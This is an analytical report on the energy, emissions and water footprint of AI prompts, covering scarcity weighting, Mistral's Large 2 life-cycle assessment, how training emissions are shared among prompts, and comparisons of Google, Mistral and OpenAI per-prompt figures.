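The effect of a data centre evaporating a million litres of water depends on its river basin, the area of land that drains into one river system. A wet basin may have plenty left for everyone else, but in a dry one the water may come from a shrinking aquifer, or from a river that farms, towns and wildlife already use almost completely.

Water-scarcity weighting can account for this difference. An analyst multiplies the water consumed in each basin by a factor that rises with local scarcity, then adds the results. Suppose a dry basin has a factor of 4 and a wet one 0.5, and a prompt consumes 0.26 millilitres of water at the data centre and 0.75 at a power plant.

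Data centre in the dry basin, power plant in the wet one: 0.26 × 4 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.4

Data centre in the wet basin, power plant in the dry one: 0.26 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.1

The prompt consumes 1.01 millilitres in both cases, but its weighted footprint is more than twice as high when the power plant is in the dry basin. Moving a data centre away from a desert may therefore do little to reduce the weighted footprint if the centre's electricity still comes from power plants there.

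An analysis cited in *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* applies scarcity weights to the water footprint of US data centres. The weighted footprint is 1.29 billion cubic metres, more than double the unweighted volume. The West and Southwest have about 20 percent of the servers but about 70 percent of the weighted footprint. By those shares, an average server there has about nine times the weighted footprint of one elsewhere.

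Scarcity-weighted results depend on how the analyst defines scarcity, and they no longer represent physical volumes of water. An annual factor can understate scarcity in a dry summer, when cooling towers evaporate the most water. Off-site water is also hard to assign to a basin, because many power plants supply the grid that a data centre uses.

Google says its new data centres in places with high water stress will use air cooling in normal operation. This should reduce its scarcity-weighted water footprint more than its unweighted water use. Outsiders can't calculate either effect for a Gemini prompt, because Google's single worldwide WUE doesn't show how much of the 0.26 millilitres evaporates in each basin.

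## Full life-cycle assessments and the share owed to training

Google's figures for the Gemini prompt leave out training, but Mistral's July 2025 life-cycle assessment of its Large 2 model includes it. Training emissions are hard to divide among prompts because the result depends on how much of a model's development counts as training and how many prompts the model goes on to answer. Plausible assumptions put training's share of a prompt's emissions anywhere from 2 to 99 percent.

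### Mistral's assessment of Large 2

The consultancy Carbone 4 did the assessment for Mistral, with support from ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) reports that two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, audited the assessment. The team used a method for "frugal AI" from AFNOR, the French standards body. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) states that the study also complies with the GHG Protocol's product standard and with ISO 14040 and 14044, the general standards for LCAs. Electricity emissions are location-based, and the boundary includes host processors, cooling and server manufacturing.

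Mistral reported results for the whole model as of January 2025, after 18 months of use, and for a single 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat. The last column of the table divides the total by the figure for one answer.

| Impact | Whole model | One answer | Total ÷ one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 20,400 tonnes CO2e | 1.14 g | 17.9 billion |
| Water consumption | 281,000 cubic metres | 45 mL | 6.2 billion |
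| Resource depletion | 660 kg antimony equivalent | 0.16 mg | 4.1 billion |

Analysts measure metal and mineral depletion in antimony equivalent, which weights each material by how fast the world extracts it relative to known reserves, so the figure is not a physical weight of metal. By Mistral AI's factors, the answer's 0.16 milligrams matches the extraction of 0.07 milligrams of gold or a kilogram of copper. That low weighting for copper is hard to reconcile with Falk and colleagues' finding that a copper heatsink accounts for 80 percent of an A100's depletion score. The two studies probably use different weightings, so their depletion results are not comparable.

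Mistral calls the second set of results "marginal impacts", meaning the impact of generating one more answer once the model exists, so the 1.14 grams excludes emissions from training. Mistral used average grid emissions rather than those of the plants that respond to extra demand, so the figure is not marginal in the stricter sense used for power grids. It also includes a share of the emissions from making servers the operator already has.

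Mistral's announcement describes the 20,400 tonnes both as the footprint of training and as the impact after 18 months of use, so it is unclear what the figure covers. The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* treats it as training plus operation, while *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions* treats it as training alone. The 18 months are also puzzling because Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, only six months before the cut-off. The period may include development or the use of earlier models.

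Mistral's infographic includes a breakdown by life-cycle stage, which supports the broader interpretation. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced the breakdown's figures.

| Stage | Emissions | Water | Resource depletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running servers for training and answers | 85.5% | 91% | 29% |
| Making, transporting and disposing of servers | 11% | 5% | 61% |
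| Users' devices | 3% | 2% | 7% |
| Data-centre construction | under 1% | under 1% | 1.5% |
| Preparing data, and developers' laptops | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Network traffic | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Mistral excludes users' phones and computers only from its figure for one answer, so its total includes them. These devices play no part in training, so that total must cover use as well.

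### What Mistral left out

The infographic combines training and answering in one row, which frustrated Willison because people ask about the split between them in every conversation about AI's energy use. Mistral published neither that split nor the number of answers, but its other figures put a rough limit on both.

At 0.16 milligrams of resource depletion per answer, the total of 660 kilograms could cover at most 4.1 billion answers. At 1.14 grams each, those answers would have emitted 4,700 tonnes, or 23 percent of total emissions. Training and other development would then account for most of the remaining 77 percent. The 23 percent limit assumes that earlier answers had the same mix of impacts as the published one, which may be wrong if Mistral changed its hardware or data centres.

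Full attribution could raise the footprint of each answer to more than four times the marginal figure, since 20,400 tonnes spread over 4.1 billion answers is about 5 grams each. The average would be higher if Large 2 had given fewer answers by January 2025, and each later answer would lower it.

Mistral also didn't report how much electricity it used for training or for each answer. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face pointed out this omission and the lack of important details about the method in *Mistral’s new “environmental audit” shows how much AI is hurting the planet*. Without energy figures, readers can't tell whether emissions are high because the model is inefficient or because the grid is carbon-intensive. If electricity caused about 1 of the 1.14 grams, the answer would have used 2.5 Wh on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, but 20 Wh on one that emits 50.

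It is also unclear whether the total includes failed training runs and experiments. The hardware results are approximate because Mistral AI found no reliable life-cycle inventory for GPUs. Carbone 4 called on manufacturers such as NVIDIA to release more data.

Mistral proposes three indicators for the industry: the total impact of training a model, the marginal impact of an answer, and the share of life-cycle impacts that comes from answering prompts. It would make the first two mandatory and the third optional. Mistral's own results can be read in more than one way, and the third indicator would have made clear which reading is correct.

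### Training's share of a prompt

Bashir and colleagues, who work for Amazon, calculated in July 2026 how much of a prompt's footprint disappears when a report omits training. They divide training emissions by lifetime prompts, then compare the result with the emissions from answering one prompt:

a = T ÷ N

f = a ÷ (a + c) = T ÷ (T + N × c)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | Total emissions from training the model |
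| N | Prompts the model answers in its lifetime: prompts per day × days in service |
| c | Emissions from answering one prompt |
| a | Training emissions assigned to each prompt |
| f | Training's share of the prompt's total emissions |

The researchers applied the formula to a leading commercial model whose training used about 45,000 megawatt-hours (MWh). They don't state the energy per prompt or the lifetime, but values of 0.35 Wh and 25 months reproduce their results. The narrow definition of training counts only the final run, while the wide one also includes the experiments and failed runs before it. The last two columns convert the shares into grams of emissions, assuming a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour.

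| Prompts per day | Training's share, narrow | Training's share, wide | Training per prompt, narrow | Training per prompt, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 94% | 99% | 2.4 g | 12 g |
| 100 million | 63% | 89% | 0.24 g | 1.2 g |
| 2.5 billion | 6% | 25% | 0.0095 g | 0.047 g |
| 10 billion | 2% | 8% | 0.0024 g | 0.012 g |

At 2.5 billion prompts a day, roughly ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, the narrow calculation is:

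N = 2.5 billion × 760 days = 1.9 trillion prompts

T = 45,000 MWh × 400 g/kWh = 18,000 tonnes

a = 18,000 tonnes ÷ 1.9 trillion = 0.0095 g

c = 0.35 Wh × 400 g/kWh = 0.14 g

f = 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.14) = 6%

The prompt's total is 0.15 grams. If the same model received only 10 million prompts a day, the total would be 2.5 grams, 17 times as much, although each answer would use the same amount of electricity. The choice of 400 grams does not affect the shares as long as training and answering use equally clean electricity.

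Training's share depends on the size of the training run. Bashir and colleagues cite final training runs from under 500 MWh to over 200,000 MWh. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, a 200,000 MWh run would raise training's share from 6 to 23 percent under the narrow definition and from 25 to about 60 percent under the wide one. More efficient answering also raises the share, because it lowers c and leaves T unchanged. Long reasoning and agent tasks lower the share because they raise c.

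Another way to compare the two is to ask when the electricity used for answers catches up with the electricity used for training. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) calls this the inference crossover point:

Days to crossover = training energy ÷ (prompts per day × energy per prompt)

If the model that took 45,000 MWh to train uses 0.35 Wh per prompt and answers 2.5 billion prompts a day, its prompts will have used as much energy as its training after 51 days. At 10 million prompts a day, this would take 35 years, far longer than any model stays in service.

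### What counts as training

The total T is uncertain even when a developer keeps good records. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) shows how T grows as the assessment's boundary widens. BLOOM's final training run took 118 days on an average of 384 GPUs at the Jean Zay supercomputer.

| What the figure includes | Emissions |
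|---|---|
| GPU electricity for the final run | 24.7 t |
| Plus idle servers, network and cooling | 39.3 t |
| Plus a share of hardware manufacturing | 50.5 t |
| Plus smaller models, tests and other work on the project | 123.8 t |

The estimate with the broadest scope is five times the one with the narrowest. Most of the extra project work was training trial models. The largest, with 104 billion parameters, caused 15.2 tonnes of emissions from GPU electricity alone. Some of these models were useful in their own right and were released to the public, so it is debatable whether all their emissions should be attributed to BLOOM.

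BLOOM's final training run caused 50.5 of the project's 123.8 tonnes of emissions, or 41 percent. The often-cited share of 37 percent, which the model's own paper, *BLOOM* (2022), also reports, covers only GPU electricity, 24.7 out of 66.3 tonnes. Bashir and colleagues mistakenly apply that share to the 123.8-tonne total.

In their table of shares, training is about five times as large under the wide definition as under the narrow one, but the factor should be about 2.5. Their narrow definition already includes idle power and manufacturing, so the matching figure for BLOOM is 50.5 tonnes, compared with 123.8 under the wide definition. The factor of five matches BLOOM's range only if it starts from 24.7 tonnes, which excludes both. With a factor of 2.5, training's share under the wide definition would be 14 percent instead of 25 at 2.5 billion prompts a day.

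More recent projects suggest that a factor of five is nevertheless reasonable, or even low. The final runs for Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations, used less than 4 percent of the computing time. The French laboratory Kyutai gave outside researchers its logs of 3,534 training runs for the model's most novel parts, and totals for the underlying language model. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* reports that design and tuning took 71 percent of the computing time. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14 percent, and another 11 percent went to safety analyses and to ablation studies, in which researchers remove or change one feature to see whether it matters.

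Final training runs took a small share of Moshi's computing time, partly because the design was new. For the language model, a fairly standard component, the final run took 15.5 percent of the computing time, compared with 3.9 percent for the speech model's main pre-training run. A developer that repeats a familiar design should therefore need fewer experiments per final run. The whole project used about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, mostly from France's low-carbon grid, and caused 319 tonnes of emissions.

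Post-training has added to the work of training a model. After the model learns from huge amounts of text in pre-training, developers train it further to follow instructions or to reason. In one stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems whose answers software can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

Morrison and colleagues measured the energy used in each stage of training the Olmo 3 models. Post-training the larger reasoning model used 98 MWh, 17 times as much as post-training the ordinary chat version. Generating practice answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens, accounted for 87 percent of that energy. Training the base model that both versions share used far more, at 1,515 MWh.

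At every post-training stage, more than 91 percent of the computing time went to development experiments rather than the final runs, compared with 68.5 percent for pre-training. The table shows the emissions of the whole Olmo 3 project.

| Part of the Olmo 3 project | Emissions |
|---|---|
| Final training runs | 647 t |
| Experiments, failed runs and other development | 2,757 t |
| Generating artificial training data | 675 t |
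| Hardware manufacturing | 172 t |
| Total | 4,251 t |

The final runs caused 15 percent of the total, so a figure that covers only those runs would have to be multiplied by more than six to give the total. Development alone took 82 percent of the computing time, excluding data generation. In the team's earlier study of models with simpler post-training, development took about half. Morrison and colleagues also cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final runs account for 10 to 23 percent of research computing costs at three major AI companies. That estimate suggests a factor of 4 to 10 for commercial developers, though some of the spending goes to models they never release.

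Léobet and colleagues, by contrast, count hardware carefully for Lucie 7B but leave out failed runs and earlier experiments. Pre-training took 574,564 GPU-hours and caused emissions of 36.7 grams per GPU-hour, or 21.1 tonnes in total. Manufacturing and other non-electricity sources accounted for 46 percent of that, and electricity for the rest. If the final run caused 41 percent of the project's emissions, as it did for BLOOM, the whole project would have emitted about 51 tonnes. At Olmo 3's 15 percent, the total would have been about 140 tonnes.

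Lucie's water figure is similarly narrow, as the 76 cubic metres covers only evaporation at the computing centre. The training run's share of the electricity was about 520 MWh. At the French factor of 0.86 litres per kilowatt-hour, the power plants that generated it consumed nearly six times as much water as the computing centre did.

T also depends on where a model is trained, even if the computation is the same. GPT-3's final run used three times as much electricity as BLOOM's but caused 20 times the emissions, because OpenAI trained it on a much more carbon-intensive grid. Bashir and colleagues recommend publishing energy and emissions separately so that readers can tell whether low emissions come from efficient training or clean electricity.

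For most commercial models, outsiders have to guess T. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) puts GPT-4's training at 15,000 tonnes, excluding preliminary runs. An earlier estimate was 12,000 to 15,000 tonnes, but this agreement is weak evidence because outside estimates tend to rely on similar guesses about hardware and training time. For BLOOM, whose records are public, the same method gave 220 tonnes instead of the published 50 to 80, mainly because of wrong assumptions about location and electricity mix.

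### How many prompts a model will answer

The number of lifetime prompts, N, is unknown when a model is released. Bashir and colleagues list models that stayed in service for 13 to 25 months before their developers withdrew or replaced them, with GPT-4 lasting longest. How long a model lasts depends partly on when competitors release a better one. Demand can also change suddenly, as when ChatGPT's traffic rose by 55 percent after OpenAI released GPT-4o. A lasting rise of that size would cut each prompt's share of training by about a third.

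Even after a model retires, outsiders rarely know how much people used it. Kron (2026), in *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query*, estimated GPT-4's lifetime prompts from ChatGPT's published user numbers. The estimate assumes that people sent as many messages per weekly user throughout as in July 2025, which gives 1.4 trillion prompts in just over two years:

10,000 tonnes ÷ 1.4 trillion prompts = 0.007 g per prompt

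Kron's printed result is a thousand times too low because of an error in converting kilograms to grams. The correct figure is still small, about 5 percent of the 0.14 grams for answering a prompt in the example above. But Kron acknowledges that other models handled some of ChatGPT's traffic. If GPT-4 answered only a tenth of ChatGPT's prompts, its training would add 0.07 grams to each prompt it answered.

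For BLOOM, by contrast, training could account for most of the emissions per request. During an 18-day test, a server running the model received 558 requests an hour and caused about 1.5 grams of emissions per request. At that rate, it would have answered 10 million requests in 25 months. Spread over those requests, the final training run's 50.5 tonnes would add 5 grams each, or 77 percent of the total. The whole project's 123.8 tonnes would add 12 grams each, or 89 percent. The test server used a US grid with seven times the emissions per kilowatt-hour of the French electricity used for training. Had it used French electricity too, training's share would be even higher.

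Estimates for whole companies also vary. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* cites an estimate that answering prompts uses 80 to 90 percent of all AI computing. Meta reported in 2021 that answering prompts caused only about a third of its machine-learning emissions. Luccioni and colleagues cite Meta's figure alongside industry estimates of 80 to 90 percent. A company's split depends on how much research it does and how many people use its products, so an industry average is a poor substitute for a particular model's T and N.

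Developers can handle the uncertainty by publishing a provisional figure and correcting it later. Suppose training causes 5,000 tonnes of emissions and the developer expects 50 billion prompts, so it assigns 0.1 grams to each. If the model is retired after only 10 billion prompts, the developer has assigned just 1,000 tonnes. Bashir and colleagues would have it spread the other 4,000 tonnes over those 10 billion prompts, raising the final figure to 0.5 grams each. Otherwise, developers could lower their reported footprints by overestimating how many prompts their models will answer.

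Many developers continue to train a model after release, which complicates both T and N. If they treat each update as a new model, the footprint per prompt jumps with each new version. If they add the update's emissions to the original total, the figure changes more smoothly, but they have to recalculate it each time. No standard specifies which method to use.

### Whether a prompt should carry training emissions

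The main argument for leaving training out of a prompt's footprint is that sending another prompt doesn't add to training emissions, which are already in the atmosphere. If someone doesn't send a prompt, training emissions stay the same and every other prompt's share rises slightly. Amortising training emissions over prompts can therefore mislead users, because the footprint per prompt falls as they send more, even though total emissions rise.

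Another objection to including training is practical, since the footprint of a prompt sent today would depend on how many people use the model next year. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for companies that use AI, notes that developers also have commercial reasons to keep token counts and the length of training runs secret. It recommends that companies relying mainly on popular models first seek data on the electricity used to answer their prompts, since training probably adds little to each one.

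The case for including training resembles the case for counting hardware. A company spends large sums on training a model because it expects people to use it, and revenue from today's prompts helps pay for the next model. Billions of prompts together influence the decision to train, even though a single prompt does not. If every per-prompt report omitted training because no single prompt caused it, the emissions from training would not be attributed to anyone.

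Leaving out training can also make a change that takes a lot of energy look like a pure saving. Suppose a developer uses 20,000 MWh to train a new model that needs 0.1 Wh less per prompt. The savings match the training energy after 200 billion prompts. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, that takes 80 days. At 10 million a day, it would take about 55 years, so the new model would increase total electricity use, even though the energy per prompt would fall from the first day.

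LCA standards favour including training. They allow researchers to exclude activities below a small threshold, typically 1 percent of energy or mass, and in Bashir and colleagues' table training exceeds that threshold even for the most heavily used model. However, the standards do not specify how to divide training among prompts. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of footprint studies, presents amortisation as only one possible approach for comparing products or policies.

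The two positions correspond to two kinds of LCA. A consequential assessment estimates what would change because of a decision, while an attributional assessment divides existing impacts among products. For a person deciding whether to send one more message, the emissions from answering it, leaving out training, are the better guide. Training should be included when a public agency chooses between two AI services or a country estimates the total footprint of AI, because the agency's choice and the country's policies can affect which models developers build.

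The amount of training depends less on demand than the number of servers does. An operator that expects twice as many prompts needs roughly twice as many machines, but it doesn't need to train twice as many models. Developers also train models to compete with one another or to learn something new. Dividing the footprint of training equally among prompts is therefore a convention for sharing responsibility and doesn't measure what each prompt caused.

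If developers separately published the emissions from answering a prompt, the training total, what that total covers and the expected number of prompts, readers could calculate emissions per prompt with or without a share of training. Mistral's proposed indicators come close to this but omit the number of prompts.

### When many firms use one model

Many companies build products on models that another developer trained. Suppose training an open model causes 10,000 tonnes of emissions and 1,000 companies use it. If each company divides the full 10,000 tonnes among its own prompts, together they count 10 million tonnes. If each treats training as the developer's responsibility, their per-prompt estimates include none of those emissions.

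The usual LCA methods for dividing a shared process don't work well for training emissions. Companies could divide the emissions by how much each one uses the model, but nobody knows the total use of a model that anyone can download. They could divide by revenue, but most would not disclose it, and a profitable product would be assigned more emissions than an unprofitable one that did the same computing.

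Bashir and colleagues describe three alternatives that the industry could adopt:

- Only the original developer reports training emissions. Other companies report any further training they do and the emissions from answering prompts.
- The developer publishes an amount of training emissions for each download or each paid request.
- Each company reports a fraction of the training emissions and explains how it chose that fraction.

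Assigning the whole footprint of training to the original developer prevents double counting, but it makes a product built on someone else's model look cleaner than an identical product from a company that trained its own. Assigning part of the footprint to each request would solve this for models that run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can count every request. Assigning part to each download would work much less well, because one copy may be used for a billion prompts and another for none. If companies choose their own fractions, the fractions may not add up to one.

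A developer can face the same problem among its own models. The larger Olmo 3 chat and reasoning models share a base that took 1,515 MWh to train. If the reports for both models included all of that electricity, they would count it twice. Dividing it equally would be simple, but dividing it by use would be fairer if one model became far more popular.

Even a good estimate of total training emissions doesn't show who should be held responsible for them. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) estimates that training the open models on Hugging Face has caused between 10,000 and 100,000 tonnes of emissions, but leaves dividing them among developers, companies and users to future work.

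## Published figures on one boundary, and the rules for reporting them

Google, Mistral and OpenAI have each published figures for a single prompt, but they count different things. By these figures, an answer from Mistral's assistant causes 35 times the emissions of a Gemini prompt and consumes 170 times as much water. Using location-based emissions for both companies' electricity reduces the emissions gap to about 12 times, and the public data aren't enough to determine what causes the rest.

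### Five figures side by side

The table compares the companies' figures with two outside estimates for ordinary chat. OpenAI's figures come from Sam Altman's June 2025 blog post, which Willison (2025) quotes.

| Source | Date | Workload | Statistic | Energy | Emissions | Water | What is included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini | Measured May 2025 | Text prompt, length not published | Median | 0.24 Wh | 0.033 g, market-based | 0.26 mL | Whole site, hardware, on-site water |
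| Mistral, Le Chat | Published July 2025 | 400-token answer | One more answer | Not published | 1.14 g, location-based | 45 mL | Whole site, hardware, upstream impacts |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Published June 2025 | "Average query" | Average, type not stated | 0.34 Wh | Not published | 0.32 mL | Not stated |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Published 2026 | 500 tokens in, about 300 out, large open models | Median | 0.31 Wh | Not estimated | Not estimated | Servers and building, without idle machines |
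| Jegham and colleagues | Published 2025 | GPT-4o, 100 tokens in, 300 out | Mean | 0.42 Wh | 0.15 g, location-based | 1.4–2.0 mL | Servers and building, on-site and off-site water |

The emissions and water figures in the last row are calculated from the energy estimate and the study's conversion factors. The water figure is a range because Jegham and colleagues are inconsistent about how much water power plants use per kilowatt-hour. They list an off-site factor of 4.35 litres, which gives 2.0 millilitres, but their total for a year of GPT-4o use matches the older US average of 3.14 litres, which gives 1.4 millilitres.

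The four energy figures are within a factor of two of each other, although one comes from meters, two from models and one from a blog post. The emissions and water figures are much further apart.

All five rows describe fairly short exchanges. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimates that attaching a 10,000-token document, about the length of a long magazine article, raises the energy use of a GPT-4o prompt from 0.3 to about 2.5 Wh, and that a 100,000-token document raises it to almost 40 Wh. Later messages in the same conversation do not use that extra energy again.

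The three company figures date from 2025 and seem to be the latest available. In the *Vals Environmental Impacts Report* (September 2026), Fowler, Almatov and Fein found that AI developers still disclosed little about their environmental impact.

Outsiders have tried to estimate the energy use of closed models. In late September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group launched CLEER, a method for estimating that use per token. Its developers measure open models on known hardware, find those that perform most like a given closed model, and use their energy figures to estimate the closed model's. The method resembles Jegham and colleagues' use of response speeds, but it is based on more than 2,400 test runs.

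CLEER's emissions estimates also depend on default settings that users can change but may not notice. The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* defaults to electricity from on-site gas generators at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour and a PUE of 1.45. With those settings, the 0.22 Wh of computing energy in a median Gemini prompt would cause 0.20 grams of electricity emissions, about nine times Google's figure of 0.023 grams.

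### OpenAI's 0.34 Wh

Altman did not say which models and machines his figures covered, or whether "average" meant the mean. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed a number from the company but noted that much was missing.

The energy figure is plausible because it lies between Google's metered median and Jegham and colleagues' estimate. If it is a mean, ChatGPT's median may be lower than Gemini's. The mean was 1.8 times the median in Oviedo and colleagues' simulation, and the same ratio would put ChatGPT's median at about 0.19 Wh.

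Altman's water figure, 0.32 millilitres, is harder to interpret. It works out at 0.95 litres per kilowatt-hour. Jegham and colleagues assume that Microsoft's data centres, which they take to host OpenAI's models, use 0.30 litres of cooling water per kilowatt-hour of computing. At that rate the query would use 0.09 millilitres, or 1.6 millilitres with power-plant water included. Altman's figure matches neither. It could be cooling water at sites that use more than Jegham and colleagues assume, or it could leave out most of the power-plant water.

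OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), a help page last updated in June 2026, cites Epoch AI's estimate of about 0.3 Wh and does not mention Altman's number. The page acknowledges that OpenAI has not yet published energy benchmarks for its own models.

The statement also predates GPT-5, which sends each prompt either to a fast model or to one that reasons at length. Jegham and colleagues estimate 0.67 Wh for a short GPT-5 prompt with minimal reasoning and 33.8 Wh for a long prompt with the most reasoning. An average from June 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how much energy a ChatGPT prompt uses today.

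### The Gemini prompt, one step at a time

Google's figure is the best starting point for a common boundary because Elsworth and colleagues publish its components. Each row of the next table changes or adds one thing and keeps the rest of the row above. The first three rows use Google's market-based emission factor and count only cooling water.

| Step | Energy | Emissions | Water | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
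| Accelerators at the most efficient sites | 0.10 Wh | 0.009 g | 0.12 mL | Metered |
| Accelerators across the fleet | 0.14 Wh | 0.013 g | 0.16 mL | Metered |
| Hosts, idle machines and building | 0.24 Wh | 0.023 g | 0.26 mL | Metered, with annual site averages |
| Location-based electricity | 0.24 Wh | 0.083 g | 0.26 mL | Grid averages |
| Hardware manufacturing | 0.24 Wh | 0.093 g | 0.26 mL | Life-cycle model |
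| Power-plant water | 0.24 Wh | 0.093 g | 1.0 mL | US average factor |
| Training, final run only | 0.29 Wh | 0.11 g | 1.2 mL | Scenario |
| Training, with experiments | 0.47 Wh | 0.17 g | 2.0 mL | Scenario |

Google's published figure of 0.033 grams does not appear in the table because it combines market-based emissions from electricity with emissions from hardware. Emissions rise tenfold and water almost ninefold between the first row and the sixth, although the median prompt and the service stay the same.

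The first three rows are based on Google's own power readings, which are the strongest data in the table, though no outsider has verified them. Their emissions and water figures also depend on annual averages for all the relevant data centres, not on readings from the ones that answered the median prompt.

Switching to location-based accounting multiplies the electricity emissions by 3.7, the largest change in the emissions column, but uses no new information about the prompt. The 345 grams per kilowatt-hour is an average for the grids that supply Google, so the true figure would be lower if Gemini runs mostly on cleaner grids and higher if it runs mostly in Asia.

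The hardware step relies on models of chip factories and assumes the hardware lasts six years. An error there matters less, because doubling the 0.010 grams would raise the total by only 11 percent.

Of the steps before training, power-plant water changes the water column the most and has the weakest evidence behind it. The factor of 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour assumes that a worldwide fleet runs on average US electricity. With the other grid factors discussed above, from France to Washington State, the total ranges from about 0.5 to 2.5 millilitres.

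Training is purely a scenario, because Google publishes neither the energy it uses to train the Gemini models nor the number of prompts they answer. The first training row borrows the 45,000-megawatt-hour run from Bashir and colleagues' example and spreads it over a trillion prompts, or about 1.4 billion a day for two years:

45,000 MWh ÷ 1 trillion prompts = 0.045 Wh

0.045 Wh × 345 g/kWh = 0.016 g

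The last row multiplies the training energy by five to allow for experiments and failed runs. If the models answered only 100 billion prompts, the two training shares would be 0.16 and 0.78 grams. The second share would be more than eight times the emissions from everything else in the table.

The table also leaves out the upstream emissions of electricity, which would add at least 0.004 grams.

### Mistral's answer and Google's prompt

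Mistral AI's figure of 1.14 grams uses location-based electricity emissions and includes hardware, so the 0.093-gram row is the one to compare it with. Neither figure includes training.

As published: 1.14 g ÷ 0.033 g = 35

With location-based electricity for both: 1.14 g ÷ 0.093 g = 12

For water, the published ratio is 45 ÷ 0.26, or about 170. Adding power-plant water to Google's figure brings it down to about 45.

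Dirtier electricity at Mistral's data centres could explain a 12-fold gap. Mistral writes that AI often needs GPUs in regions with carbon-intensive grids. Comparing hardware emissions can help test this explanation, because they don't depend on the data centre's electricity. In Mistral's breakdown for the whole model, making, transporting and disposing of servers causes 11 percent of emissions. If the share is similar for a single answer, hardware accounts for about 0.13 grams, or 13 times Google's 0.010 grams.

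The simplest explanation is that an answer from Le Chat used roughly a dozen times as much hardware for the same period, or the same hardware for a dozen times as long. This test is only rough because the 11 percent also covers training, Mistral AI had to approximate the footprint of its GPUs, and the two companies may count different equipment.

The hardware share also gives a rough idea of how much electricity Mistral used. Hardware makes up 11 percent of Google's location-based total as well, which suggests that the two companies' grids have fairly similar emissions per kilowatt-hour. At Google's 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, the remaining gram or so of Mistral's emissions would correspond to about 2.9 Wh per answer.

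Model size is an obvious possible explanation for the extra energy. Large 2 has 123 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, while Google's models use only part of their network at a time. Mistral AI reports that a model's impacts are roughly proportional to its size, so a tenfold difference in the parameters used per token could account for most of the gap, but Google does not publish the size of the model that serves its median prompt.

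However, size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If Google's ratio of accelerator energy to total energy applied, the GPUs would account for about 1.7 Wh of the site's 2.9 Wh. In the ML.ENERGY benchmark, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters used 0.04 Wh per answer on fully loaded servers, and one with 405 billion used 0.21 Wh. A model the size of Large 2 should fall between the two, far below 1.7 Wh. Without batching, the 70-billion-parameter model used 1.72 Wh, which would scale to about 3 Wh for Large 2. Mistral's figure is therefore consistent with servers running fairly small batches, perhaps because the company had far fewer users than Google. Older chips or slower software could have a similar effect.

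Jegham and colleagues use their own method to estimate emissions of 0.82 grams for a 300-token answer from Large 2, or 1.09 grams for 400 tokens. This is almost the same as Mistral's figure, and they treat the match as support for their method. That support is weaker than it looks because their figure excludes the hardware that Mistral's includes. They also assume batches of eight, which is consistent with Mistral's batches being small but doesn't show that they were.

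Adjusting for answer length could narrow or widen the gap. If the median Gemini answer has 100 tokens, length alone would account for nearly a factor of four. If it has more than 400, the gap per token is larger than 12-fold.

The 45-fold gap in water is nearly four times the 12-fold gap in emissions, so it needs a further explanation. If running the servers accounts for about 42 of the 45 millilitres, as Mistral's breakdown suggests, then an energy use of 2.9 Wh implies water use of 14 litres per kilowatt-hour. The corresponding figure for the Gemini prompt, including cooling and power plants, is 4.2 litres.

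Mistral's method probably counts more than 4.2 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. The company calls its indicator "Water Consumption Potential" but does not publish the factors behind it, so readers can't tell how it treats hydroelectric reservoirs. Mistral could also have used about 10 Wh per answer at 4.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, but then its electricity would have to emit only about 100 grams per kilowatt-hour, and hardware would probably make up much more than 11 percent of the total.

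The next table shows what each company has published about the possible causes.

| Possible cause | Mistral | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Model size and design | 123 billion parameters, all active | Partly active models, sizes not published |
| Hardware | Not published | TPUs and GPUs, mix not published |
| Utilisation | Not published | Energy of idle machines, but not batch sizes |
| Answer length | 400 tokens | Not published |
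| Grid emissions | Not published | 345 g/kWh on average |
| Water | Name of the indicator, but not the factors | 1.15 L/kWh on site |

Because every row has a gap on at least one side, outsiders can't calculate how much any of these causes contributes. Mistral could settle much of the question by publishing the electricity used per answer, and Google by publishing the length of the median answer.

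### Less energy per prompt, more electricity in total

A company's total electricity use can rise even as each prompt uses less. Suppose a service answers 100 million prompts a day at an average of 1 Wh each, which takes 100 megawatt-hours a day. A year later, it uses 0.25 Wh per prompt but answers 600 million a day, so its total has risen to 150 megawatt-hours a day.

Google's electricity use grew by 37 percent in 2025, the largest increase in its history, according to its chief sustainability officer (Brandt, 2026, *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*). That total covers the whole company, so it doesn't conflict with the 33-fold fall in energy per median Gemini prompt, and it doesn't show whether Gemini's electricity use rose or fell.

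The accounting method matters even more for a company's total emissions than for a single prompt. Brandt reports that Google's operational emissions fell by 2 percent in 2025, but that figure is market-based. Location-based emissions per kilowatt-hour barely changed between 2024 and 2025, so location-based emissions from Google's electricity must have risen roughly in line with its electricity use, by about 38 percent. Supply-chain emissions rose by 25 percent, which Brandt attributes partly to new AI infrastructure and partly to suppliers in Asia whose grids have too little clean power.

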